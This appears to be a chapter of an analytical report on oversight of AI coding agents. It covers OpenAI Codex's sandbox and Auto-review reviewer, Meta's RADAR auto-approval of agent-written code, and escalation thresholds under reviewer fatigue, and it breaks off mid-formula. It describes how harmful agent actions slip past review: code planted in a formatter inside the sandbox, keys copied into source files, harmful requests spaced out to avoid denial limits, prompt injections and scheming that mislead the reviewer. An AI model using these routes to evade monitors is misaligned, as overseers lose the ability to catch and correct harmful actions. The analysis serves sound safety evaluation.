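OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does much the same work as Claude Code but uses a different test to decide which actions need review. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. It can act within those limits without review but has to ask permission for anything beyond them, so the sandbox boundary is the routing rule.

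By default, the request goes to the user. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional setting that sends most of these requests to a second agent instead. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the setting as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. A harmful action that would not have reached the user therefore does not reach the second agent either.

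### Which actions cross the boundary

According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the standard settings for a coding project let Codex edit files in the project folder and read most other files on the computer, but not use the network. A few folders in the project are read-only, including the one where the version-control program Git keeps its records.

Suppose a user asks Codex to clean up old branches. Deleting a branch on the shared server requires the network, and deleting a local one changes Git's protected folder, so Codex has to ask in both cases. But Codex can delete a source file containing a day's uncommitted work without asking, because the file is inside the project. The boundary depends on what an action touches, which is only a rough guide to how much damage the action can do.

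OpenAI gives an example of serious harm that starts inside the sandbox. Codex could insert malicious code into a formatting tool installed in the project folder. Git often ignores the files of installed tools, so the change might not appear in its list of modified files. If the user's editor runs that tool whenever a file is saved, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox without Codex ever having to ask permission.

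The standard settings also let Codex read sensitive files, such as those containing access keys. With the network off, it can't upload a key directly, but it could copy one into a source file that the user later publishes.

Some actions outside the sandbox also skip review, because users and administrators can write rules that always allow commands beginning with certain words. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples from the company's own setup, such as commands that only display proposed code changes or the state of a server. Rules this narrow reduce oversight only slightly.

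Other rules are much broader. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can run almost any program. One user had allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off. Each such rule leaves some actions outside the sandbox unreviewed.

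### What the second agent does with a request

Auto-review handles requests to run commands with wider permissions, use a blocked network connection, edit files outside the permitted folders or open a new website. It also handles calls to connected apps and services that require approval. But requests to operate a desktop application still go directly to the user.

The second agent receives the request and a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their output. It doesn't receive Codex's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

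Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's text or tool output. Auto-review's fuller input could help it determine whether a computing job belongs to the user, but hostile text from a web page or a misleading explanation from Codex can also influence its verdict.

Under the default policy, Auto-review should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, broadly weakening security and causing irreversible damage. It can approve a risky action if the user has clearly asked for it. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a denial and must either find a safer method, without working around the denial, or ask the user.

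Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed harmful requests with harmless ones could make more than three harmful attempts. If every sixth request were harmful and Auto-review approved the rest, the agent would never reach either limit. If each harmful attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be 26% after three attempts and 64% after ten. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, but the denial limits are weaker against an agent that spaces out its harmful attempts.

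A user can approve a denied action for one retry. The retry also goes through Auto-review, which can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

To show how often each outcome occurs, Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| Outcome | Actions | Share of all actions |
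|---|---:|---:|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 | 92.80% |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 | 7.20% |
| Auto-review approved | 713 | 7.13% |
| Auto-review denied | 7 | 0.07% |
| After a denial, Codex continued by a safer path | 4 | 0.04% |
| After a denial, Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 | 0.03% |

With Auto-review, the user received three approval requests instead of the 720 they would have received under manual approval. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the type of work, the environment and the sandbox settings.

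The escalation rate to people is therefore 0.03%. If all seven denied actions were harmful, a person would see at most three of them. Auto-review stopped the other four without human help, so they still count as catches. But the user can't catch harmful actions among the 713 approvals or the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, and the breakdown doesn't show how many of those were harmful.

### What the recall figures measure

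OpenAI tested safety mainly on artificial cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, someone would have to search a million requests to find 100 harmful ones. At 720 requests per 10,000 actions, collecting that million would take about 14 million actions.

| Test | What counts as a catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---:|
| Synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review denies the action | 90.3% |
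| Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | Auto-review denies the action | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all types of attack | Auto-review denies the action | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard cases | Auto-review would reject any action in the run | 96.1% |

The overeager actions include unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. This test probably best matches the everyday mistakes of an agent that is trying to help.

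The 99.3% recall figure covers prompt injections that try to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, recall falls to 90.2%, so the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8%. Recall on the added types alone must be below 90.2%. If they made up half of the cases, it would be about 81%.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the additional missed actions because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the actions may have been too mild to block. But Trębacz and colleagues don't specify in the post whether the researchers judged severity before or after seeing the verdicts, and a miss is easier to excuse once the verdict is known.

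MonitoringBench is a set of recorded agent runs that contain hidden attacks. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring methods, describes the benchmark's hard portion as 1,037 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 received an ordinary system-administration task and one of four covert malicious tasks. OpenAI may have used a different version of the benchmark in April.

The 96.1% figure is a rate per run, so it can't be compared directly with the others. If a run contained ten actions and Auto-review had an independent 28% chance of rejecting each, it would reject at least one in about 96% of runs. The rejected action could be harmless or come after the harm had occurred. Auto-review could therefore score high on this test and still miss most individual harmful actions.

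Rejections of harmless actions matter more in longer runs. Auto-review denied about 0.9% of requests in OpenAI's sample of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, if verdicts were independent, a run with 50 requests would have a 36% chance of at least one denial even if nothing was wrong. The post doesn't give the share of harmless runs that Auto-review flags, which a reader would need to interpret the 96.1%. It also gives no sample sizes for the safety tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how uncertain the percentages are.

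Artificial cases can also miss failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those incidents. The failures were the model's and not necessarily Auto-review's, but they are a reason not to assume that Auto-review's 90.3% recall on artificial cases holds for real ones.

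### Recall on all harmful actions

Auto-review can deny only the requests that reach it. Let q be the share of harmful actions that cross the sandbox boundary. If Auto-review's recall on those actions is 90.3%, then

overall recall ≤ 0.903 × q

Overall recall could be lower than this product because some actions that cross the boundary skip review under an "always allow" rule.

OpenAI's post gives no value for q, so the two below are assumptions, applied to 100 harmful actions.

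| Assumed q | Run inside the sandbox | Cross the boundary | Auto-review stops at most | Overall recall at most |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 81 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |

At q = 0.5, a flawless reviewing agent would stop only about five more harmful actions, because 50 never reach it. At q = 0.9, it would stop about nine more, and ten would still get through the sandbox without review.

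In Ji and colleagues' stress test of Claude Code, 91 of 142 unsafe actions (64%) reached the classifier, so q can be well below 1. If q were also 0.64 for Codex, its overall recall would be at most 58%. This is not an estimate for Codex, because the two products exempt different actions and the test deliberately invited mistakes.

The value of q also depends on how a company configures the sandbox. If Auto-review receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends first changing the boundary to let Codex edit specific folders or run specific commands, but warns that broad command rules often "erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

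Even a narrow change can move some harmful actions out of review. If such a change lowered q from 0.9 to 0.8, the maximum overall recall would fall from 81% to 72%, while Auto-review's score on the synthetic cases would stay at 90.3%. The company would see fewer requests but no sign that recall had fallen.

This calculation leaves out some of the harm that the sandbox prevents without any review, such as when Codex tries to upload a file, finds the network blocked and gives up. These abandoned attempts are not included in q, which counts only harmful actions that run inside the sandbox or that Codex asks to run outside it.

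### Why agreement with users measures usability

OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a March 2026 sample of internal traffic that included only requests users had already approved. OpenAI rightly presents this figure as a measure of usability, because it shows how rarely Auto-review would have blocked something a user had allowed.

As a measure of safety, it could give a less safe agent a higher score. Suppose users had approved 1,000 requests, including five harmful ones that they hadn't read closely. A reviewing agent that approved everything would score 100%, while one that stopped only the five harmful requests would score 99.5%. The sample also leaves out requests that users refused, which are probably more likely to be harmful.

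Users probably don't read every request closely. Trębacz and colleagues themselves write that fatigue or lack of expertise leads people to approve commands they don't fully understand. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. These are self-reports, and they don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

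The 0.9% of requests that Auto-review denied are also ambiguous. Some denials may be needless interruptions, and others may catch dangers that the users missed. To tell which are which, someone would have to judge those requests without relying on the users' original decisions.

### The case for Auto-review and its limits

OpenAI mainly argues that frequent approval requests push people into less safe habits. Some switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, and others write very broad rules or approve requests without understanding them. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a similar choice for Windows users before Codex had a sandbox there. They could approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or turn off all restrictions.

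OpenAI also sees an advantage in using a separate agent, because Codex may treat the boundary as an obstacle to finishing its task, while the second agent only decides whether an action should run. Separating the two also makes the approval policy easier for OpenAI to test and improve.

How much safety Auto-review adds depends on what its users would otherwise do. In Full Access mode, no action goes to a reviewer, so even 45% recall would be a large improvement. The same boundary applies to users who approve requests by hand, so their catch rate can't exceed q either. If they stopped 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would catch about 12% of harmful actions at q = 0.9, compared with up to 81% for Auto-review. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of actions. For someone who knows the system well and reads each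 request carefully, Auto-review could be less safe than manual approval.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most Codex Desktop usage at OpenAI, measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes. They don't say how many of Auto-review's users previously used Full Access and how many approved requests by hand. Without that split, readers can't tell from the adoption figure how much safer OpenAI's own use became.

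OpenAI says that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent into approving commands. It also says that Auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or it could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never examines its actions. OpenAI recommends other monitoring for these risks, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

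Long tasks create a related problem, because a series of permitted actions can lead to a harmful result. OpenAI wrote in July that safety on such tasks also requires asking what outcome a sequence of actions is "working toward", and it added monitoring of whole runs for its long-task model. Auto-review receives some of the earlier conversation, but it gives a verdict only when Codex asks to cross the sandbox boundary, so it never judges a harmful sequence that stays inside.

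OpenAI could also find such actions through Codex's logs, which its security team uses to investigate alerts from employees' computers. An AI system first sorts the alerts and passes its analysis to people. This process can reveal harm that the boundary missed, but usually after the action has run.

### Changes since the April tests

A new option lets users hand approvals to Auto-review when they start Codex, without editing a settings file, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a blog post about the August release. OpenAI also lists Auto-review among its protections for persistent agents, alongside the sandbox, separate agent identities and activity monitoring.

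The published recall figures come from April, when Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions. A newer model might therefore raise recall on the requests that reach it, but it wouldn't change q unless the boundary changed too.

In Trajectory Labs' more recent tests, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review turned on. If every attack had needed one request to cross the boundary, and Auto-review had denied 99.3% of those requests, at most 0.7% of attacks could have succeeded, even if the agent had obeyed every injection. The 99.3% figure therefore doesn't describe how the whole system performed on these attacks. Auto-review may have approved a larger share of harmful requests than in OpenAI's test, or some attacks may have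 succeeded without reaching it. The success rate alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

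## Meta's RADAR: deciding which code changes skip human review

Meta applies a routing rule to finished work, whereas Claude Code and Codex check an agent's commands while it works. Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), examines each proposed code change, or "diff", and decides whether it can "land" (join the company's shared codebase) before anyone has read it.

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, significant lines per change landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

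Meta's own staff produced the figures on RADAR, and the company hasn't released the underlying data, so outsiders can't check them.

### The path of an agent-written change

RADAR first checks where a change came from. Changes made by deterministic codemods, scripts that make one fixed kind of edit across many files, skip both the risk score and the model review because people have already approved the script. If the edit is wrong in one file out of a thousand, RADAR has no check that would catch the error, although Meta's ordinary tests may.

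Changes written by a language model face more checks. Some come from AI codemods, whose settings people have vetted. Others come from RACER, a Meta system that generates changes from runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for recurring jobs. RADAR checks each runbook's record over the previous 60 days and caps its daily changes at between 10 and 2,000, depending on the runbook.

The change must then pass three layers of checks:

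- *Fixed exclusions.* The change can't involve open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts. It must also come from an approved source.
- *The Diff Risk Score.* A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and the score must fall below a set percentile.
- *Model review.* A language model reads the code, looking for safe patterns, such as the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as altered business logic that needs human judgement. It approves the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no risk signal.

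A change that passes all three stages lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If it fails any stage, it goes to human review. The score and the model review both rely on language models that read the same code, so they may miss the same harmful changes, as Yang's two model judges did.

RADAR also handles changes written by people, in two steps. The first lets the author land a change immediately and have someone review it later. The second applies stricter criteria and can waive the later review.

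RADAR excludes open-source code, but its approach has spread to open-source development. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers. It does this through GreenLight, an open-source take on RADAR.

### What P5, P20 and P50 mean

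The Diff Risk Score is older than RADAR and has many other uses. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes it as a fine-tuned version of Llama, the company's language model, and reports 19 uses for Meta's risk tools. One is to allow low-risk changes during a code freeze, a period such as a holiday shopping week when Meta restricts changes to avoid outages.

RADAR's thresholds are percentiles of this score, counted from the safest change upwards.

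| Threshold | Changes that pass the score | Changes the score sends to people | Where Meta uses it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| P5 | Safest 5% | Riskiest 95% | Default for changes written by people |
| P20 | Safest 20% | Riskiest 80% | AI bots and runbooks not on an approved list |
| P50 | Safest 50% | Riskiest 50% | Approved runbooks with a safe record |

Even if a change passes the score threshold, the other layers can still send it to a person. The P20 and P50 thresholds apply in one large organisation within Meta and its partners, and other organisations can set their own. Meta also writes that this organisation has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score effectively no longer filters their changes, which is hard to reconcile with the P20 and P50 thresholds. Where this is true, the language model's review has to do most of the filtering.

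A percentile ranks a change's risk against that of other changes but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta sets the cut-off for a code freeze. Engineers run the risk model on three to six months of past changes and set the limit at the score that the desired share of those changes exceeds.

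Suppose Meta did the same for RADAR and its agents began to write code twice as likely to cause incidents. If engineers recalculated P50 from the new changes, half would still pass and would cause twice as many incidents as before. If they kept the old cut-off and the scores rose with the risk, fewer changes would pass and the review queue would grow.

### How many incident-causing changes the score finds

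Meta illustrates the Diff Risk Score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If people review only the flagged changes, their recall can be at most 60%.

That ceiling doesn't apply at P50, where the score flags half of all changes. If the model ranked the remaining 90% of changes no better than chance, flagging another 40% of all changes would catch four-ninths of the incident-causing changes it had missed, bringing the total to about 78%. A better ranking would catch more. The exact ceiling depends on the full curve of the share of incidents caught at each share of changes flagged.

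Meta has published three points on this curve for an earlier version of the score. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested several models on 181,052 changes made in one part of the company between July and early October 2023. Meta had traced 305 incidents to these changes. The model then in use was a logistic regression, a statistical formula combining about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched and whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents. The best new model was a language model trained on Meta's past code changes and the incidents they caused.

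| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model | Incidents the language model missed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 225 of 305 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 176 of 305 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 35 of 305 |

A P50 threshold on the language model would therefore have had a recall of 88.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 92%. The same model flagged 88.8% of 160 incidents in another part of Meta that it hadn't trained on, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. Recall at P20 and P5 must be at least as high, because those thresholds send more changes to people, but the published table stops at 50%.

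When 10% of changes are flagged, the measured recall is 42.3%, well below the 60% in Meta's illustration. The score may have improved since 2023, or the illustration may use round numbers.

Mockus and colleagues did publish a full curve, but for two regression models from 2023. The better model caught 60.8% of incidents when it flagged 27.3% of changes. They chose that point to match the share flagged by an older routing rule, which used a fixed list of folders that experts considered risky. Although the experts knew the code well, their list caught only 38% of incidents, not far above the 27.3% expected from random selection.

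The 88.5% figure is probably the best published guide to how well RADAR's score works at P50. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, presented in July 2026, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues still describe the score as using the language model that Abreu and colleagues tested. But the code changes in that test date from 2023, before agents produced much of Meta's code. A model that learned which human changes cause trouble might be worse at ranking agents' mistakes.

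The figure also covers only incidents that Meta traced to code changes. Other incidents are caused by hardware failures, network problems, and changes to configuration (the settings that control how software runs). Meta wrote in 2025 that it had separate models for configuration changes, but that these were at an earlier stage.

A flag also does little good if the author can dismiss it. During a three-day code freeze in July 2023, Meta's tools flagged 26% of changes. About a third of those landed anyway after the author selected a pre-approved reason.

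Paraspatki and colleagues studied a stronger response to a flag. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, Meta assigned an additional reviewer and warned the author if they tried to land the change without approval. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. However, a lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. The riskiest 5% also included only about a quarter of incident-causing changes in the 2023 data.

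Amazon's Prime Video has developed a similar model. On data from 2024, it had a recall of 78.8% and a precision of 92.6%, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). The paper suggests that Prime Video could use the model to relax code freezes "without compromising safety", but the model would miss some harmful changes that a freeze would stop. About 5% of Prime Video's changes have historically caused incidents, so about 500 of every 10,000 changes would be harmful, and at that recall the model would let about 106 of them through. Prime Video had not yet tested the model during live events.

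### What the safety results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Meta reports that developers reverted (undid) the landed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and that the landed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Meta's researchers say that these comparisons aren't causal estimates.

A low incident rate is expected, because RADAR selects changes that look safe. The test by Abreu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much selection alone can lower the rate. When the language model split the 2023 changes in half, the safer half caused 35 incidents and the riskier half caused 270, although both had gone through Meta's usual review. If RADAR had landed exactly the safer half, and skipping human review had made no difference, its incident rate would have been about one-eighth that of the other changes.

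Besides using the score, RADAR excludes sensitive code, favours runbooks with good records and looks for simple edits, such as removing unused code. These filters could account for much of the remaining gap between one-eighth and one-fiftieth. The results are good evidence that the changes RADAR lands rarely cause recorded incidents, but they don't show that automated review is safer than human review of the same changes.

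Randomly sending some qualifying changes to human reviewers would allow a fair comparison, but the trial would have to be very large. In the 2023 data, Meta traced about 17 incidents to every 10,000 changes. If that rate still held for other changes, RADAR's rate would be about one in 30,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of RADAR's rate, the trial would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group, more than RADAR has reviewed so far.

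The choice of denominator also makes the results look better. Meta calculates the incident and revert rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, but a change can't cause an incident until it lands. There are 1.6 times as many reviewed changes as landed ones. If all the incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, and the comparison rate covers only landed changes, the incident rate per landed change is about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, instead of 1/50. The revert rate is then just over half that of other changes, instead of one-third.

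Alternatively, the incident count may include changes that RADAR rejected and people later landed. The reported rate would then mix the results of automated and human review, and dividing by 1.6 wouldn't separate them.

Meta also concludes that relaxing its threshold from P25 to P50 did not reduce safety. At P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. But Meta gives one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,290 changes, without separating those made before and after the threshold moved. If the incident rate had tripled over the last fifth of those changes, the overall rate would have risen by only 40%. The combined rate can't rule out a recent increase, especially when incidents are so rare.

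The gain in speed is hard to interpret too. Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably the figure means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. Changes simple enough for RADAR might have closed faster than average even with human review.

### Would a person have caught the incidents?

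According to a footnote to Meta's results, experts examined every incident by hand, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Meta probably means that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. Read literally, though, the phrase could mean only that no reviewer had noticed the problem, which would be unsurprising for changes that nobody reviewed.

On that reading, human reviewers would have caught none of the faults in these changes, so sending the changes to them would have prevented nothing. This is plausible because the changes had already passed a language model's review, which probably removed many obvious faults. Human reviewers at Meta also miss many faults. The 305 incidents in the 2023 data came from changes that had gone through the usual review.

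The evidence is limited, however, because at the rate of one in 30,000, RADAR's 535,290 changes would have caused only about 18 incidents. Finding that people would have caught none of 18 is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 15%. Anthropic's paid testers stopped dangerous commands at roughly that rate, although the two tasks are very different.

The experts also had to imagine what a reviewer who didn't know the outcome would have seen. Faults usually seem easier to spot in hindsight, so the experts should have been more likely to say that a reviewer would have caught the fault. But they were judging their own company's system, and Meta doesn't explain how they reached their verdicts.

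### Estimating recall from incidents

Meta's incident records can be used to estimate recall without asking reviewers to judge anything. When a service fails, Meta investigates the cause and records any code change that triggered it, including changes that no one reviewed. Abreu and colleagues point out that area experts identify these changes by hand, whereas most researchers who study software faults have to guess which change was responsible.

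The routing rule's recall is the share of incident-causing changes that went to a human reviewer before landing. The rest landed through RADAR without human review, so they count as misses.

Let f be the share of all changes that RADAR lands. If those changes cause incidents at 1/50 the rate of the others, they account for this share of all incidents:

f / (f + 50 × (1 − f))

If f is 0.5, this share is about 2%, so recall would be about 98%. This result depends on f, and 0.5 is only an assumption. The table shows three values of f and the effect of using a ratio of 1/31 or counting reverts instead of incidents.

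| Assumed share of changes landed by RADAR | Its share of incidents at 1/50 | Its share of incidents at 1/31 | Its share of reverts at 1/3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 25.0% |
| 80% | 7.4% | 11.4% | 57.1% |

Subtracting any of these percentages from 100% gives the implied recall. Recall falls as RADAR handles a larger share of changes, even if the relative incident rate stays the same. At f = 0.8, recall would be about 93%.

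The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as harm. At f = 0.5, recall is 98% for incidents but only 75% for reverts. Developers sometimes revert a change as a precaution, so a revert isn't always a sign of harm, but reverts can reveal faults too small to become incidents.

These estimates are for all of RADAR, while the earlier 88.5% is for the risk score alone. The whole system can have a recall of 98% because its other layers can flag harmful changes for human review when the score misses them.

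### What the incident record leaves out

The incident record omits harmful changes that reviewers stopped, which makes the routing rule's recall look slightly lower than it is. Suppose one incident came from a RADAR change and 50 came from changes that people had reviewed. Counting only these incidents gives a recall of 50/51, or 98%. But if reviewers stopped half of the harmful changes they saw, they saw 100 in total, and the true recall is 100/101, or 99%.

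The same omission could hide a more serious problem in the risk score, which is based on past incidents. Suppose one kind of fault appeared in 1,000 changes and reviewers caught 990, leaving 10 incidents. Another kind appeared in 100 changes and reviewers caught half, leaving 50 incidents. The training data would contain five times as many incidents of the second kind, but without review, the first kind would cause ten times as many as the second. The score can therefore rate a change as low-risk because reviewers usually catch that kind of fault.

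Mockus and colleagues found a related distortion. Changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents, probably because engineers already give difficult changes more attention. The model can't estimate how risky these changes would have been without that attention. However, Meta has now landed 331,720 changes through RADAR and reports few incidents. If changes were often scored as safe only because they had been well reviewed, some of the resulting faults should have shown up by now, as long as they were the kind Meta records.

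Many faults are not recorded as incidents. According to Abreu and colleagues, a problem becomes an incident if it affects a product's core functions with no workaround, leads to many critical customer reports, or raises an important issue such as privacy, security or billing. Developers may fix a smaller fault without opening an incident, and a security hole may go unrecorded for years if nobody finds it. When several changes land close together, investigators may also blame the wrong one.

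Even a modest number of unrecorded harms could reduce recall considerably. Suppose that 50 harmful changes went unrecorded in addition to the same 51 incidents, one of which came from a RADAR change. If RADAR landed half of the unrecorded changes, it would have let through 26 of 101 harmful changes, and recall would be 74% instead of 98%.

Gradual damage to code quality is even harder to count. An agent might copy code into a new file instead of reusing the original. One copy does little harm, but after a hundred such changes, a developer who fixes a fault in the original may miss several of the copies. If a missed copy later causes an outage, investigators may blame the incomplete fix rather than the changes that created the copies. Meta acknowledges that its metrics don't directly measure how easy the code will be to maintain.

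Human review also teaches engineers about parts of the codebase they didn't write. Meta's researchers analysed this effect and found the trade-off favourable for now, since the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review. They warn that the trade-off may not stay favourable as RADAR takes on more of the work.

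## How many actions to escalate when reviewers tire

Meta sends a code change to a person when the change's risk score is above a chosen percentile. Any company whose routing rule produces a score has to choose such a cut-off, which determines both the share of harmful actions that reach reviewers and how much work reviewers get. Escalating more actions raises recall, but if reviewers get worse as the queue grows, it can also reduce the share of harm they stop.

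### One threshold sets recall and workload

Suppose a rule gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that score 60 or more. Lowering the threshold to 40 also escalates every action that scores from 40 to 59. This raises recall if any of those actions are harmful, but it also lengthens the review queue. The company can't raise recall without escalating more actions unless it finds a better score.

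A risk–coverage curve shows the options for how much work to escalate. Coverage is the share of work that the system accepts without review, and risk is the error rate within that share. Chatrath and colleagues drew one curve for each of their 16 clinical-audit agents, using the agent's stated confidence as the score. When the score is informative, risk falls as coverage falls, because failures are the first cases sent to review.

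The curve doesn't show recall directly, but a short formula converts it:

recall = 1 − (coverage × risk at that coverage) / overall failure rate

Sonnet 5 was wrong in 27.5% of its audits overall and in 16.3% of the half in which it stated the most confidence. A clinician who reviewed the other half would have seen about 70% of its wrong audits. For GPT-5.4 the figure is about 62%. Reviewing a random half would have caught 50% on average, so stated confidence is a fairly weak score for choosing which of either agent's audits to review.

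### How false alarms fill the queue

Jarmak points out that a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. Suppose a company is choosing between two thresholds for agents that take a million actions, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful actions in the queue | 80 | 90 |
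| Harmless actions in the queue | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Review time at 33 seconds each | 92 hours | 459 hours |

The 33 seconds is the median time people took with the most informative approval prompt tested in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The lower threshold requires about 4,000 more reviews for each of the ten extra harmful actions it escalates. If the company has only 92 hours of reviewing time, reviewers would have less than seven seconds per action at that threshold.

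Reviewers with only seven seconds per action will probably miss more problems, even if they aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches this result with a mathematical model of a queue. Checking one item carefully delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who sensibly weighs that delay will check fewer items carefully as the queue grows. If busy periods are also riskier, careful checking becomes rarer when it would be most useful.

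### Turan's 125 actions

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, independent researcher Emre Turan looked for the best threshold for a coding agent. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set is deliberately hard and includes disguised attacks, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text, and harmless actions that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of installed packages. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small language model, Claude Haiku, scored the rest from 0 to 100.

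Turan set a penalty of 50 for letting a "block" action run, 5 for letting a "needs approval" action run, and 1 for escalating a safe action. Catching every dangerous action required a threshold so low that the rule also flagged nearly 100% of the safe ones. The policy with the lowest penalty escalated almost everything. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, scored the actions, the policy with the lowest penalty let only a small fraction of them through.

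This result depends heavily on the costs and the mix of actions. The set has only 42 safe actions, so a perfect score would save at most 42 by not escalating them, which is less than the cost of missing one catastrophe. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 cost ratio drives the result.

In ordinary traffic, the same penalties favour letting most actions run. If we leave out the middle category, escalating an action carries a penalty of 1, and leaving it unreviewed carries an expected penalty of 50 times its probability of being catastrophic. Escalation is therefore better only when that probability is above 2%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the probability for an action with no warning signs is far below 2%.

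### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Turan alone labeled which actions in this study were dangerous. To see how contestable those labels were, Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 mentioned earlier measures agreement between these simulated reviewers, so it is at best a stand-in for agreement between people. Their majority verdict matched Turan's label on 74% of the actions.

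The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious reviewer called only 45 safe. This disagreement can halve a rule's measured recall. If a rule escalated exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic reviewer considered unsafe, its recall would be 100% by that reviewer's labels but at most 48% by those of the cautious reviewer, who considered 80 actions unsafe.

A company therefore needs to define harm before it tunes a threshold. Otherwise it can raise a low recall figure by deciding afterwards that the missed actions weren't serious. The company can also report recall twice, once for actions that every labeller calls harmful and once for those they disagree about.

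Turan limits the argument to judgements that are subjective and whose consequences appear late. In bank fraud, by contrast, investigators can eventually find out whether many of the transactions were fraudulent, and can check the decisions of both the rule and the reviewer against what they found.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan then simulated what happens when the reviewer tires. The formula for the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

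r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

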